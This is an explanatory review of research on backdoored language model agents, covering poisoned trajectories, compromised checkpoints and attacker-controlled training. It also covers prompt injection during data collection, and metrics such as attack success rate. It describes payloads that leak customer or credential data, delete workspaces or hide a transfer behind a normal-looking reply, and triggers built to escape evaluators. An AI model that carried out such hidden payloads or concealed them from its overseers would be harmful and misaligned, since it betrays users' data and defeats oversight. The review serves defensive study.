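# Backdoors in language model agents when attackers control fine-tuning data and training methods

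## Agents, fine-tuning and backdoors

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model learned in training and that stays hidden until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in its input. Researchers first described backdoors in image recognition systems and later found them in text models. The subject became more pressing once developers began to connect language models to tools. A language model that works in a loop of reading, calling tools and reading the results is called an agent. If an agent can run commands, send requests and edit files, a backdoor can make it leak a customer record or empty a folder.

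The model inside an agent is often the work of several parties. A company may download a base model from a public repository, obtain recordings of other agents at work, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on those recordings. An outsider could plant a backdoor at any of these stages, whether they control a small part of the data, all of it, or the training method as well. Attackers usually do this by poisoning the training data, which means adding material they have chosen.

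### One agent task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. Suppose a user asks it to add a diagram to a project's readme file. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools with the format each one expects, a note on the current folder, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "print the readme file". The harness, not the model, runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The model now has the file's contents in its input and can request an edit. The loop stops when the model returns a message instead of a tool call. A single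 user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, expresses the same loop in symbols. At step k, the harness gives the model f a context c(k), and the model returns an action, a(k) = f(c(k)). If the action is a tool call, an executor E runs it and returns an observation, o(k) = E(a(k)). The next context is c(k) with the pair (a(k), o(k)) appended. Many agents also write out reasoning before each action. The recorded sequence of observations and actions from one task is called a trajectory, and trajectories are used to train the next agent.

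Two details of this loop matter for backdoors. First, whatever a tool returns goes back into the model's input, so text from a web page or a database record can influence the next action just as the user's request can. Second, the harness mostly checks the form of a tool call. If the tool's name and arguments fit the declared format, the harness runs the call, unless the user has set it to ask for approval first.

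### How developers build an agent

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) divides building an agent into acquiring a base model, collecting trajectories, and fine-tuning the model on them. The trajectories may come from people doing tasks by hand, from outside suppliers, or from a stronger "teacher" model that the developer runs in a live environment. Developers increasingly rely on teacher models because they are cheaper than people.

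*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent open project that carried out this process at full scale. The team started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and gathered tasks from four sources, including synthetic software bug reports and questions that people had written about Linux. A teacher model, GLM-4.7, attempted the tasks inside isolated test computers. The team discarded every trajectory with fewer than five turns and fine-tuned the base model on 100,000 of the rest. The resulting agent averaged 44.8% across seven benchmarks, 3.9 points above the best earlier model built on open data. Of the five teachers the team compared, GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the benchmarks, but the agents trained on its trajectories performed worst. Developers therefore have good reason to try trajectories from many origins and keep whatever raises the score.

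The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs. The model's policy, π, is the rule that turns what the model reads into probabilities over what it does next. For each context x with recorded output y, SFT adjusts the weights to minimise −log π(y | x), which makes the recorded output more likely in similar contexts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as imitation. As with imitation generally, the result depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

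Developers also conventionally train agents by computing the loss only on text the agent itself produced. *Cowork-Gym* (2026), a recent method for training office-work agents, does this and uses user messages and tool results only as context. Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) follow the same rule in *AgentTune*, a software library for training agents, and give tool calls double weight because they consider a malformed call more damaging than clumsy prose. The convention is sensible, but it also suits an attacker. The model learns what to do after reading the text of a web page, though not how to write that text, and a backdoor needs only a link between something the model reads and something it does.

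Reinforcement learning (RL) often follows as a second stage. The model tries tasks itself, and training adjusts it towards actions that earned reward. The goal is to maximise the expected reward r(x, y) over outputs y that the model generates, with no recorded answer to copy. In their RL experiments on a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, Raoof and colleagues based the reward only on whether the attempt passed the task's tests. RL helped much more after SFT. Averaged over three benchmarks, the base model scored 2.7%, and RL alone raised this only to 3.6%. After a modest round of SFT, the model scored 15.1%, and adding RL raised this to 21.7%. This is probably because a model that almost never completes a task almost never earns a reward to learn from. So SFT on somebody's trajectories tends to come first, even where much of the later training is RL.

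Several named techniques recur in the experiments on backdoors:

- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights W₀ and trains only two small matrices, B and A, whose product the developer can later merge into the model as W₀ + BA.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model or an RL loop.
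- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of RL that compares the rewards of several attempts at the same prompt with one another, and so, as Jiang and colleagues explain, does without the extra network that older methods train to estimate expected reward.

LoRA does little to change the basic problem, but it makes fine-tuning results easier to share. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used it to cut the size of the saved result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Once the LoRA weights are merged into the model, the saved set of weights, or checkpoint, has the same shape as the original, so a recipient has no separate component to inspect.

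### The definition of a backdoor

With the policy notation in place, the definition is short. Let o be what the agent observes and t the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues define a backdoored policy π as one that switches between a normal policy N and a malicious policy M:

π(o) = M(o) if t appears in o

π(o) = N(o) otherwise

The payload is the action that the attacker wants from M, for instance a tool call that sends data to an outside server.

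An attacker wants a backdoored agent to misbehave when a trigger is present and behave normally otherwise, but training only approximates this. The backdoor may fail to fire when the trigger is present, may fire when it is absent, and may make the model worse at ordinary tasks, so researchers report attack success, false-trigger and task success rates separately. Papers also differ on what "normal" means. Boisvert and colleagues define it as the policy that carries out the user's task correctly, while Syros and colleagues require the poisoned model to behave almost as it did before the attacker fine-tuned it. The difference matters to evaluators because someone who has the original checkpoint can run it beside the suspect one, whereas a correct policy for the same tasks may exist only in theory.

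In an example from Boisvert and colleagues, the agent is a shop's assistant with tools for looking up customers and changing orders. A customer wants to check the address on an account and swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw puzzle for a 500-piece one. In the clean trajectory, the assistant asks for an email address, calls the lookup tool, reads the customer record, changes the order, and tells the customer the price difference that will be refunded.

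The poisoned version begins and ends the same way, but the record returned by the lookup contains an extra passage, written like routine small print, that acts as the trigger. The assistant's next action is a tool call that sends the customer's name, address, payment details and order numbers to a remote server. It then changes the order and announces the refund. The customer gets the smaller puzzle and a polite closing message that doesn't mention the transfer. A grader who looked only at the order would mark the task as complete. SFT computes the loss on the assistant's actions, including the transmission, so the model learns to send the data after similar passages. If the great majority of training examples show ordinary service, it learns to provide ordinary service in all other cases.

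Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, distinguish triggers in the user's request from triggers in an intermediate observation, such as a tool result. In one of their shopping examples, a request for a certain type of product sets off the backdoor, and the agent searches only for one brand's goods. In another, the request contains no trigger, and the behaviour starts when that brand appears in the search results. They argue that with a chat model, the attacker typically knows a secret trigger and uses it against whoever runs the model, while an agent's trigger can be a common phrase that ordinary customers set off without knowing. This contrast seems a little overdrawn, since an attacker could choose a common phrase for a chat model too. Triggers in observations are more distinctive of agents, because they let an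 attacker reach the agent through a web page or a file without sending it a message.

### Prompt injection and poisoned memory

Prompt injection looks like a backdoor from the outside, but it works through the agent's input. The attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a web page or a tool's output, and the agent follows them as though they came from the user. This requires no access to training, and the attack stops working once someone removes the text. With a backdoor, the model has already learned the instruction and stores it in its weights, so the trigger does not have to contain an instruction or even look suspicious. If someone deletes a page containing the trigger, the model will still react to the next one, and every copy of the checkpoint has the same behaviour.

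A prompt injection during data collection can create a lasting backdoor in a model fine-tuned on that data. Boisvert and colleagues placed injected instructions in the environment where a teacher model was collecting trajectories. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and its obedient trajectories went into the training set of a smaller student model. They then tested the student on the same instructions. Before fine-tuning, it carried out the malicious action in 17% of tasks on τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and in 41% on WebArena, a benchmark of web navigation. After fine-tuning, the figures were 100% and 91.65%.

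It is harder to tell how much of that rise the poison caused, because the same fine-tuning also made the student far more competent, raising its task completion on WebArena from 0.6% to about 16%. A model that can barely operate a website may fail to obey an injection for the same reason it fails at other tasks. A student fine-tuned only on clean trajectories would be a fairer baseline than an untrained one. Still, competence alone seems unlikely to explain the rise from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench, where the untrained student already completed more than a fifth of its tasks.

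An attacker can also poison an agent's memory. Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions or search a document store before they act, and an attacker who can write to either one can plant text that steers later tasks. Unlike a backdoor planted through fine-tuning, this attack requires no training and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so wiping the poisoned notes or document store removes it.

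The literature does not use the word "backdoor" consistently. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a framework for comparing attacks, applies it to triggers in an agent's planning, memory and tool-use stages, and models an attack as a change to one component that spreads through the rest of the workflow. This broad usage is reasonable for tracing how an attack unfolds, but less helpful for deciding how to respond, because cleaning stored documents and retraining the model fix different problems. Results on backdoors in this broad sense therefore provide little evidence about fine-tuned weights unless the experiment changed the weights.

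### What tool access changes

A backdoored chat model produces text, which a person or program must act on before it does harm outside the conversation. In an agent, the harness acts on the model's output immediately. Syros and colleagues conclude that only the agent's privileges limit the damage, and note that these are often the same as the user's. For example, a coding agent that runs under a developer's account can typically read and delete whatever the developer can.

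Sandboxes, which confine a program to certain files and network connections, reduce the harm a backdoored agent can do, but perhaps by less than a user would assume. The Codex sandbox, as Bolin describes it, applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

Boisvert and colleagues point out that a payload has to be an action the agent's harness supports, because any other action only produces an error. An evaluator can therefore start from the agent's tools and permissions and work out the worst that any payload could do. Removing one tool reduces the possible harms but does not eliminate them. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that if a deployment blocks outgoing network requests, an attacker could instead try to change permissions, delete data, or email sensitive content through an approved connection.

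Permissions also offer limited protection, because the payload may need no more access than the task does. Yang and colleagues describe an agent asked to delete one file in a folder. It moves to the folder and lists the contents, as it should, but then deletes everything there. A permission setting that allows the requested deletion would not obviously prevent the others. In another of their examples, the agent translates a text correctly but always uses a translation service chosen by the attacker. The only evidence is in the record of which tool the agent called.

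## What the attacker controls

To plant a behaviour in an agent's weights, an attacker has to change something in the agent's training. Somebody who can only edit a web page has far fewer options than somebody who trains the whole model. Security researchers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can change, what they know and what they can't control. Two papers on agent backdoors can describe quite different dangers if their threat models differ.

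### The NIST capability categories

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. For generative AI, which includes language models, they list four capabilities:

- training data control, where the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples
- model control, where the attacker modifies the model's parameters
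- resource control, where the attacker edits documents or web pages that the model will read in use
- query access, where the attacker sends inputs to the deployed model.

Vassilev and colleagues' separate list for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) has six entries. It shares training data control, model control and query access, and adds control of test inputs, limits on the attacker's power to change labels, and source code control. An attacker with source code control can alter the learning algorithm, including its random number generator or a third-party library. They connect this power with backdoors in particular, because a company that outsources its training gives it to the contractor.

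The generative list omits source code control, which makes it awkward to use for assessing agents. The nearest category is model control, and its examples are public fine-tuning services and openly available weights. That category would include both a customer who uploads a file of examples and someone who writes the training program, although they can do very different things.

### Data poisoning and model poisoning

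*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning by whether the attacker changes the training procedure. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the data, and the victim trains the model with their own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the procedure, for instance by writing a new loss function, and gives the victim a trained model. The attacker may also change the data. Vassilev and colleagues use slightly different definitions, in which a data poisoner controls a subset of the training data and a model poisoner controls the model and its parameters.

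An attacker can fine-tune a model on poisoned data using standard software and then publish the model, so the victim never sees the data. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, calls this data poisoning, even though it describes the attacker as having "full control over the training process". It also rates data poisoning as highly practical because it requires access only to training data. That rating suits an attacker who slips examples into someone else's dataset, but it is less informative about an attack that also needs favourable training settings.

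Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore test the attack in advance. In practice, a data supplier may not be able to do this. Evaluators benefit most from establishing who runs the training job.

### Access through the data

The most distant point of entry is the pretraining corpus, the text from which a base model first learns language. Developers often assemble it from lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their contents. This attacker has to guess which pages a developer will download and cannot control how the developer filters the text or trains the model afterwards. If the list's publisher supplies cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of the original files), the developer can detect later substitutions,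 but not pages that were poisoned from the start. Agents are probably harder to attack this way, because the payload must be a valid tool call and the model may learn that format only in later training.

An attacker can poison training data indirectly by injecting prompts into web pages or tools during data collection. Boisvert and colleagues assume that this attacker knows how the agent perceives its environment and which actions it can take, but has no access to the dataset. Even when the teacher model follows the injected prompt, the resulting trajectory must pass the developer's quality checks. In the web experiment, one copy of Llama-3.1-70B assigned goals to the recorded trajectories, and another judged whether each trajectory made sense for its goal. Only trajectories with high scores went into the training set, which contained 1,242 poisoned samples out of about 54,000. The attacker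 can't choose the poison rate, as someone editing the dataset could, because it depends partly on how well the attack works.

A supplier of trajectories has an easier job than the owner of a web page, who has to trick a teacher into producing the malicious action. The supplier can write that action directly into the record, where it serves as the answer the model should learn, like a label in a classifier's training data. In Boisvert and colleagues' threat model, the supplier needs to know the formats that the agent uses, but needs no access to the model's weights or to the fine-tuning run. The developer still chooses the base model, the rest of the data and any screening. In the same study's customer-service tests, 100 poisoned trajectories among about 4,000 were enough for a reliable backdoor.

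An attacker who supplies the whole dataset can set the poison rate and also choose the clean examples, which affect how well the agent does its ordinary work and how selectively it responds to the trigger. A vendor that sells a company all its training trajectories has this control, but can't pick the base model or add another round of training.

### Hosted fine-tuning services

Hosted fine-tuning separates control of the data from control of the algorithm. A customer uploads examples, the provider trains a model on them, and the customer can then use it. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker in the customer's position as able only to upload data and observe outputs. Placing this attacker in NIST's category of model control is also defensible, since the upload changes the model's parameters. But the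 survey's narrower description seems more useful for backdoors, because the customer cannot rewrite the training code.

The customer may be the victim or the attacker. A supplier may poison the trajectories without the customer's knowledge before the customer uploads them, or the customer may poison the data and then offer the finished agent to the public.

In either case the provider can intervene. Li and colleagues' survey describes BackdoorAlign, a defence that works like a backdoor. The provider adds its own safety examples to the customer's data, each marked with a secret prefix, and later puts the same prefix before every user input to trigger the safe behaviour. Eleven such examples restored safety almost to its original level. The defence works only while the provider controls both the training and the prompts. It addresses the loss of safety training in general, so it would not necessarily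 stop a hidden tool call in an otherwise harmless task.

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum, a customer quoted an email saying that OpenAI was winding the service down. Active customers can fine-tune models until January 6, 2027, and their models will remain available until OpenAI retires the base models.

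Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has by contrast expanded its fine-tuning services. In February it extended hosted reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models, including GPT-OSS and Qwen, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). A month later it added 12 open-weight models to another service, where customers can choose between SFT, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). AWS also offers fine-tuning of several of its Nova models and of Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku.

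A customer who can choose between SFT and RL controls more than the data, because that choice gives them some influence over the training objective. They would have much more influence if they could also define the reward. For open-weight models, the provider's restrictions do less to stop a determined attacker, who can download the model and train it elsewhere.

### Control of the training algorithm

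Anyone who runs the training job can change the objective, which is the quantity that training tries to minimise or maximise. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues express the objective for a backdoored model as a sum of two losses:

L = L_clean + λ · L_backdoor

L_clean measures the model's error on ordinary examples. L_backdoor measures how far its output is from what the attacker wants when the trigger is present, and λ sets the weight of L_backdoor in the total loss. An attacker who runs the training job can set λ directly, while one who only supplies data can influence the balance only roughly, by including more or fewer poisoned examples.

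Attackers who control the training method can also add terms to the training objective that would be very hard to imitate with data alone. Li and colleagues' survey describes one such attack, Gloaguen and colleagues' finetuning-activated backdoor. One term in its objective simulates the victim's later fine-tuning, and another keeps the released model's outputs close to those of the original. The malicious behaviour emerges only after the victim trains the model. Gloaguen and colleagues tested the attack on models with at most 3 billion parameters, and it worked much less well when the victim's task conflicted with the backdoor, so it may not carry over to large agents.

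An attacker who controls the training algorithm can choose the number and order of training stages. Syros and colleagues implant the backdoor with SFT, which damages the model's ordinary coding ability, and then use RL to repair the damage. An attacker who only supplies trajectories cannot add the RL stage. However, developers often run RL after SFT anyway, so an honest developer could repair the damage for the attacker. In one test by Boisvert and colleagues, RL on clean tasks improved the agent's performance and left the backdoor in place.

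During RL, the attacker can also write the reward. If the reward depends only on whether the agent finishes the task, a payload that doesn't interfere with the task doesn't lower the reward. An attacker can go further and reward the payload itself when the trigger is present. Syros and colleagues treat such adjustments as optional in their method.

The optimizer is the rule, with its own numerical settings, that converts errors into changes to the weights. Training also relies on random choices that an attacker might manipulate. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. An attacker who interferes with that randomness could make the model less accurate on chosen categories. This attack targets classification and is not an agent backdoor, but it shows that inspecting the dataset cannot rule out tampering.

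The person who controls the training code may not be the person who trains the model. Training software relies on third-party libraries, many of them open source. An attacker who compromised one could backdoor a model even if its developer had chosen every trajectory with care. Vassilev and colleagues consider attacks through source code or training settings hard to mitigate. Other fields have methods for verifying that a program does what it should, but the randomness in machine learning makes these difficult to apply.

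An attacker who has the model's weights may not need to train it. The survey by Li and colleagues describes BadEdit, which writes a link between a trigger and an output directly into selected layers, using about 15 examples. The tests mainly covered classification, fact editing and dialogue sentiment. A long agent task is a much harder target, so these results are little evidence of whether BadEdit would work on one.

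### Three published threat models

Boisvert and colleagues study an attacker who contributes trajectories and, separately, one who publishes a compromised base model. Syros and colleagues study an attacker who chooses both the data and the training method.

| | Direct trajectory poisoning (Boisvert and colleagues) | Backdoored base model (Boisvert and colleagues) | Attacker chooses data and method (Syros and colleagues) |
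|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplies | Trajectories for somebody else's dataset | Model weights for a developer to fine-tune | A fine-tuned open-weight checkpoint |
| What they can change | A small fraction of the trajectories | The weights, before the developer's training | All the trajectories, the training procedure, the trigger and the payload |
| What they must know | The agent's observation and action formats | The same formats, and how to distribute a compromised checkpoint | The target harnesses, their tools and how they present context |
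| What they do not control | The rest of the data and the training run | The developer's data and training schedule | The victim, the harness they use and the system it runs on |
| Who runs the last planned training | The developer | The developer | The attacker |

Experiments with a backdoored base model test whether the backdoor survives a developer's own fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues created their compromised models by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, with poison rates of 50% on τ-Bench and 25% on WebArena. Few contributors to a shared dataset could reach such rates, but a model's publisher easily could. The researchers did not change the training objective to make the backdoor last, so their experiments may understate what a publisher with full control of training could achieve.

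An attacker who only contributes trajectories doesn't know how the developer will train the model, while one who publishes a model knows exactly how it was trained but has to anticipate how strangers will use it. Syros and colleagues argue that much of the information the publisher needs is public. Anyone can connect a harness to a model on their own computer and record every prompt and tool result the harness sends, even if the harness is proprietary.

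### Where strong access is realistic

Full control is a realistic assumption because anyone who trains and publishes their own checkpoint has it. In *BackdoorLLM*, Li and colleagues describe attackers who train models locally and release them through public platforms such as Hugging Face, which requires no break-in. Syros and colleagues add that the publisher can advertise some harmless improvement, while users know little about the training data. Nobody has an established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors, and a reviewer can't read weights as they would read source code.

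The harder part may be getting people to use the checkpoint. Fendley and colleagues report that the four most popular models on Hugging Face account for more than 250 million downloads, but a new upload from an unknown publisher could easily attract none. A strong benchmark score would help, and some of Syros and colleagues' poisoned models beat the clean baseline. An attacker could also publish a small LoRA adapter for a popular model, which Li and colleagues treat as a separate form of access in their survey. The user then merges the backdoor into a base model they have good reason to trust.

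An attacker would need an insider, a break-in or a compromised library to control both the fine-tuning data and the training method in a developer's own pipeline. A company that outsources training is an exception because it gives the contractor control of both.

It is less clear how easily an outsider could poison a developer's data. In their survey, Li and colleagues doubt that attackers can usually write to a victim's fine-tuning set, because developers tend to use carefully curated private data. But they also report that organisations typically rely on crowdsourcing or community contributions for instruction data. Each description is probably true of some developers. A firm that records its own staff at work is much less exposed than a team that combines public collections of trajectories.

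In the older cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe, attackers fed hostile data from outside to Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, which all kept learning after release. None of these systems was a language model agent, but a developer who regularly fine-tunes an agent on records of its use would give attackers a similar opportunity.

### What the attacker cannot choose after release

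The attacker that Syros and colleagues describe has no control over the checkpoint once it is public. The attacker cannot select a victim but can choose a trigger that a certain kind of user is likely to encounter. For example, in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) build agents that respond to the topic of a conversation by retrieving stored user information and hiding it in an outgoing search request.

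The attacker cannot choose the harness either, and a payload may depend heavily on it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Zhang and Pei's attack needs an agent that can read structured session memory and contact a server the attacker controls. It calls these design choices realistic but avoidable, and treats the experiment as evidence that the attack is feasible, not that it is common. A user who blocks connections to unknown servers could defeat this payload without knowing that the model has a backdoor.

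The recipient also controls later changes to the checkpoint, such as fine-tuning it, merging it with another or quantizing it (storing its weights at lower precision to save memory). Any of these changes might weaken a backdoor, but an attacker can sometimes exploit them. Gloaguen and colleagues use the recipient's fine-tuning to activate the backdoor. The survey by Li and colleagues describes work by Egashira and colleagues in which a model behaves normally at full precision but maliciously once the recipient quantizes it. An evaluator who tests only the original download would miss both attacks.

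The attacker usually cannot decide when the trigger appears. They may own a web page that contains it, but they can't make a particular agent visit. Ordinary events can also supply the trigger, so backdoor attacks on agents don't always require control of test inputs, although Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoor attacks require this as well as control of training data. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an attack by Pallakonda and colleagues in which the agent behaves correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year, then adds a tool call that leaks credentials. An evaluator who runs every test with today's date would see a normal agent.

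## How exploitability is measured

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know its trigger, so they can run the agent with and without it and count the outcomes. Most published figures on agent backdoors come from such counts. Nearly all are percentages, and most are called "attack success rate", but the counting rules vary so much that an agent with a rate of 90% in one study can be less dangerous than an agent with a rate of 60% in another.

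### Five rates

In each trial, an evaluator can record whether the trigger was present (T) and look for four events. The agent may emit the payload as a tool call (E), the payload may take effect (S), the agent may show that it noticed the trigger (R), and the agent may complete the user's task (C). If P(A | B) is the share of trials with B in which A also happens, the rates are:

- emit rate = P(E | T)
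- attack success rate (ASR) = P(S | T)
- false-trigger rate (FTR) = P(E | no T), or in some studies P(S | no T)
- recognition rate = P(R | T)
- task success rate (TSR) = P(C), in trials with or without the trigger, depending on the study

Almost every study uses attack success rate (ASR) as its main metric. Measuring ASR requires knowing the trigger, so a company that has downloaded a suspect checkpoint usually can't do it. ASR also doesn't reflect severity, since leaking one email address and erasing a disk each count as one success.

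The emit rate includes attempts that fail, for instance because the agent garbles the payload. Syros and colleagues report both the emit rate and the success rate, and the two are equal in most of their tests. In one condition, though, their smaller model tried in 41.3% of trials to install a hook that leaks the user's commands, and succeeded in 32.7% of trials. Failed attempts matter because a call that fails in one harness might work in another.

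FTR measures how well the backdoor stays hidden. Syros and colleagues count every trigger-free trial in which the agent emits the payload. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, count only those in which the malicious outcome occurs. Boisvert and colleagues define ASR and TSR but not FTR. Both versions of FTR cover only one known payload, so they would miss an agent that did other damage. An average FTR can also hide a problem confined to one repository. One of Syros and colleagues' models had an FTR of 5% across five repositories, but all the cases came from one repository, where the agent emitted the payload in 5 of 20 runs. FTR differs from a detector's false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that a defence flags.

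Huang and colleagues measure recognition by training the agent to write a specific phrase when it recognizes a trigger, with a different phrase for each type of trigger. They can then check for the phrase separately from the malicious act. In three of their models, further training taught the agent to acknowledge a trigger but decline to act on it, and the phrase still appeared in every triggered trial. The attack success rate (ASR) alone could not have distinguished these models from ones that no longer recognized the trigger. A recognition rate far above the ASR can also mean that the trigger now sets off a different payload, so they check whether one backdoor's trigger produces another's action.

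Huang and colleagues reason that the recognition rate must be at least as high as the attack success rate, because an agent has to notice a trigger to act on it. But an agent can notice a trigger without mentioning it. When Syros and colleagues removed all mention of the trigger and payload from the reasoning in their poisoned examples, their larger model still carried out the payload in 60.9% of trials on familiar tasks. A recognition phrase is therefore useful mainly to researchers who trained the model to produce it.

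TSR shows whether the agent is still useful, but it has to be compared with a baseline. The unmodified model that Huang and colleagues started from completes only 50% to 69% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a score of 60% may be no loss. It also matters whether the trigger was present, because only triggered runs can reveal a payload that interferes with the task. For example, when Boisvert and colleagues trained one web agent to go to an attacker's website instead of leaking data, they recorded an ASR of 69% and a TSR of 5%. Syros and colleagues measure usefulness without the trigger, on separate coding benchmarks, while *BackdoorAgent* scores task success in the triggered runs.

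### Comparing attack success rates

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures exploitability by searching the agent's output for the payload command, without running the command. Its main metric, Pass@32, is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contains the payload.

| Study | What counts as a successful attack | What the percentage is a share of |
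|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | The agent calls the data-sending tool with the attacker's address | Tasks |
| Huang and colleagues | The simulated environment shows the malicious outcome | Triggered trials |
| Syros and colleagues | The payload runs and has its intended effect | Runs in which the agent came across the trigger |
| Hu and colleagues | The payload command appears in the output | Prompts, with 32 attempts at each |
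| *BackdoorAgent* | The agent shows the behaviour the attacker specified, which varies by task | Triggered trials |

The choice of denominator can change a result substantially. Syros and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent never opened the file or folder containing the trigger. For their smaller model with the command-leaking payload, at the higher of two poison rates, they report an ASR of 94.8%, averaged over five repositories. Their figures for the individual repositories imply that they excluded ten of 100 runs and that the payload took effect in 85. The 94.8% figure measures how often the model responds to a trigger it has met, while 85% measures the risk of running these tasks in a repository that contains the trigger.

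The definition of attack success rate (ASR) can change even within a paper. Syros and colleagues' formal definition counts an attack as successful if the harness accepts the payload call, but their experiments count it only if the call achieves its effect. Studies also use different models, triggers, payloads and poison rates. Ranking attacks by published ASR would mix all of these differences, so comparisons are safest within a single study that changes one thing at a time.

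### From 32 attempts to one

In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the largest model had a Pass@32 of 10.5%. To convert this into a rate per attempt, suppose at first that every attempt has the same chance p of producing the payload. The chance that all 32 attempts at a prompt fail is (1 − p)³², so

1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.105

(1 − p)³² = 0.895

p = 1 − 0.895^(1/32) ≈ 0.0035

This gives a rate of about 0.35% per attempt. Real prompts differ in how often they produce the payload, so the true average must be higher. Pass@32 counts each prompt only once, however many of its attempts succeed. In the extreme case, 10.5% of prompts would produce the payload on every attempt and the rest never would, so Pass@32 and the average rate per attempt would both be 10.5%.

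The function g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)³² is concave, so by Jensen's inequality its average over the prompts is at most its value at the average p. A Pass@32 of 10.5% therefore requires an average p of at least 0.35%. Hu and colleagues report a measured rate of 1.8% for the same model, about five times this minimum. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in some of the prompts, or in some of the three training runs that the figure averages.

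Hu and colleagues justify Pass@32 by noting that a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and users, and the attacker needs only one success. But those users would presumably make different requests, while Pass@32 repeats the same one. If an attack succeeds in 1.8% of attempts on average and the trigger appears in 32 randomly drawn requests, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%. Pass@32 would then considerably understate the risk over many varied requests, even though it is much higher than the rate per attempt.

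### The main test beds

Boisvert and colleagues used two sections of the customer-service benchmark τ-Bench. The retail section has 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks, and the airline section has 25 of each. The benchmark gives each finished conversation a reward, and a reward of 1 means the agent completed the task. They score the attack separately, counting it as successful if the agent sends data to the attacker's address.

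WebArena-Lite has 165 web navigation tasks. The agent reads a text version of each page, and Boisvert and colleagues insert the trigger where the agent can read it but a human visitor would not see it. The benchmark's own check again determines task success, and the attack succeeds if the agent sends the user's goal to a remote server. The agent they started from could not make such a request, so they added that ability. Their WebArena-Lite results therefore apply to web agents that can call outside services.

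AgentDyn is a modified version of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection in agents that call tools. It pairs ordinary user tasks with malicious ones, and Huang and colleagues used its sections on daily life, banking and office work. The payloads included deleting a file, changing a password and transferring money. Software checks the state of the simulated environment to decide whether each task succeeded, for example whether the money has moved. This is stricter than searching the output for a command, because a malformed transfer request changes nothing. However, it could leave an agent's failed attempts uncounted.

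Syros and colleagues tested coding agents in copies of five public GitHub repositories. They put the trigger in a file name or inside a file, then gave the agent an ordinary task that would lead it to the trigger, such as describing how the project's tests are organised. The agent ran in a harness that developers use, with a limit of 30 turns and 10 minutes. They ran each task 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without it.

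These conditions are closer to everyday use than a simulated shop, but the tasks are small, such as writing a two-sentence summary of a repository. Such tasks provide little evidence about how an agent behaves when it encounters the trigger after an hour of work on a difficult bug.

### Familiar and unfamiliar settings

An in-distribution test uses new examples of the kind the model saw in training, while an out-of-distribution test changes the setting. Syros and colleagues ran both, using held-out tasks from their training collection for the first and the five repositories for the second. At the lower poison rate, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 85.9% and 100% on the held-out tasks, depending on the model and payload, but only 32.7% to 63.4% in the repositories. Testing only on the held-out tasks would have made the backdoor seem much more reliable than it was.

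Results also varied greatly between repositories. At that poison rate, the smaller model deleted its workspace in all 20 triggered runs in one repository and in none of the 20 in another. More runs in the same five repositories would measure each rate more precisely, but would do little to predict the rate in other repositories.

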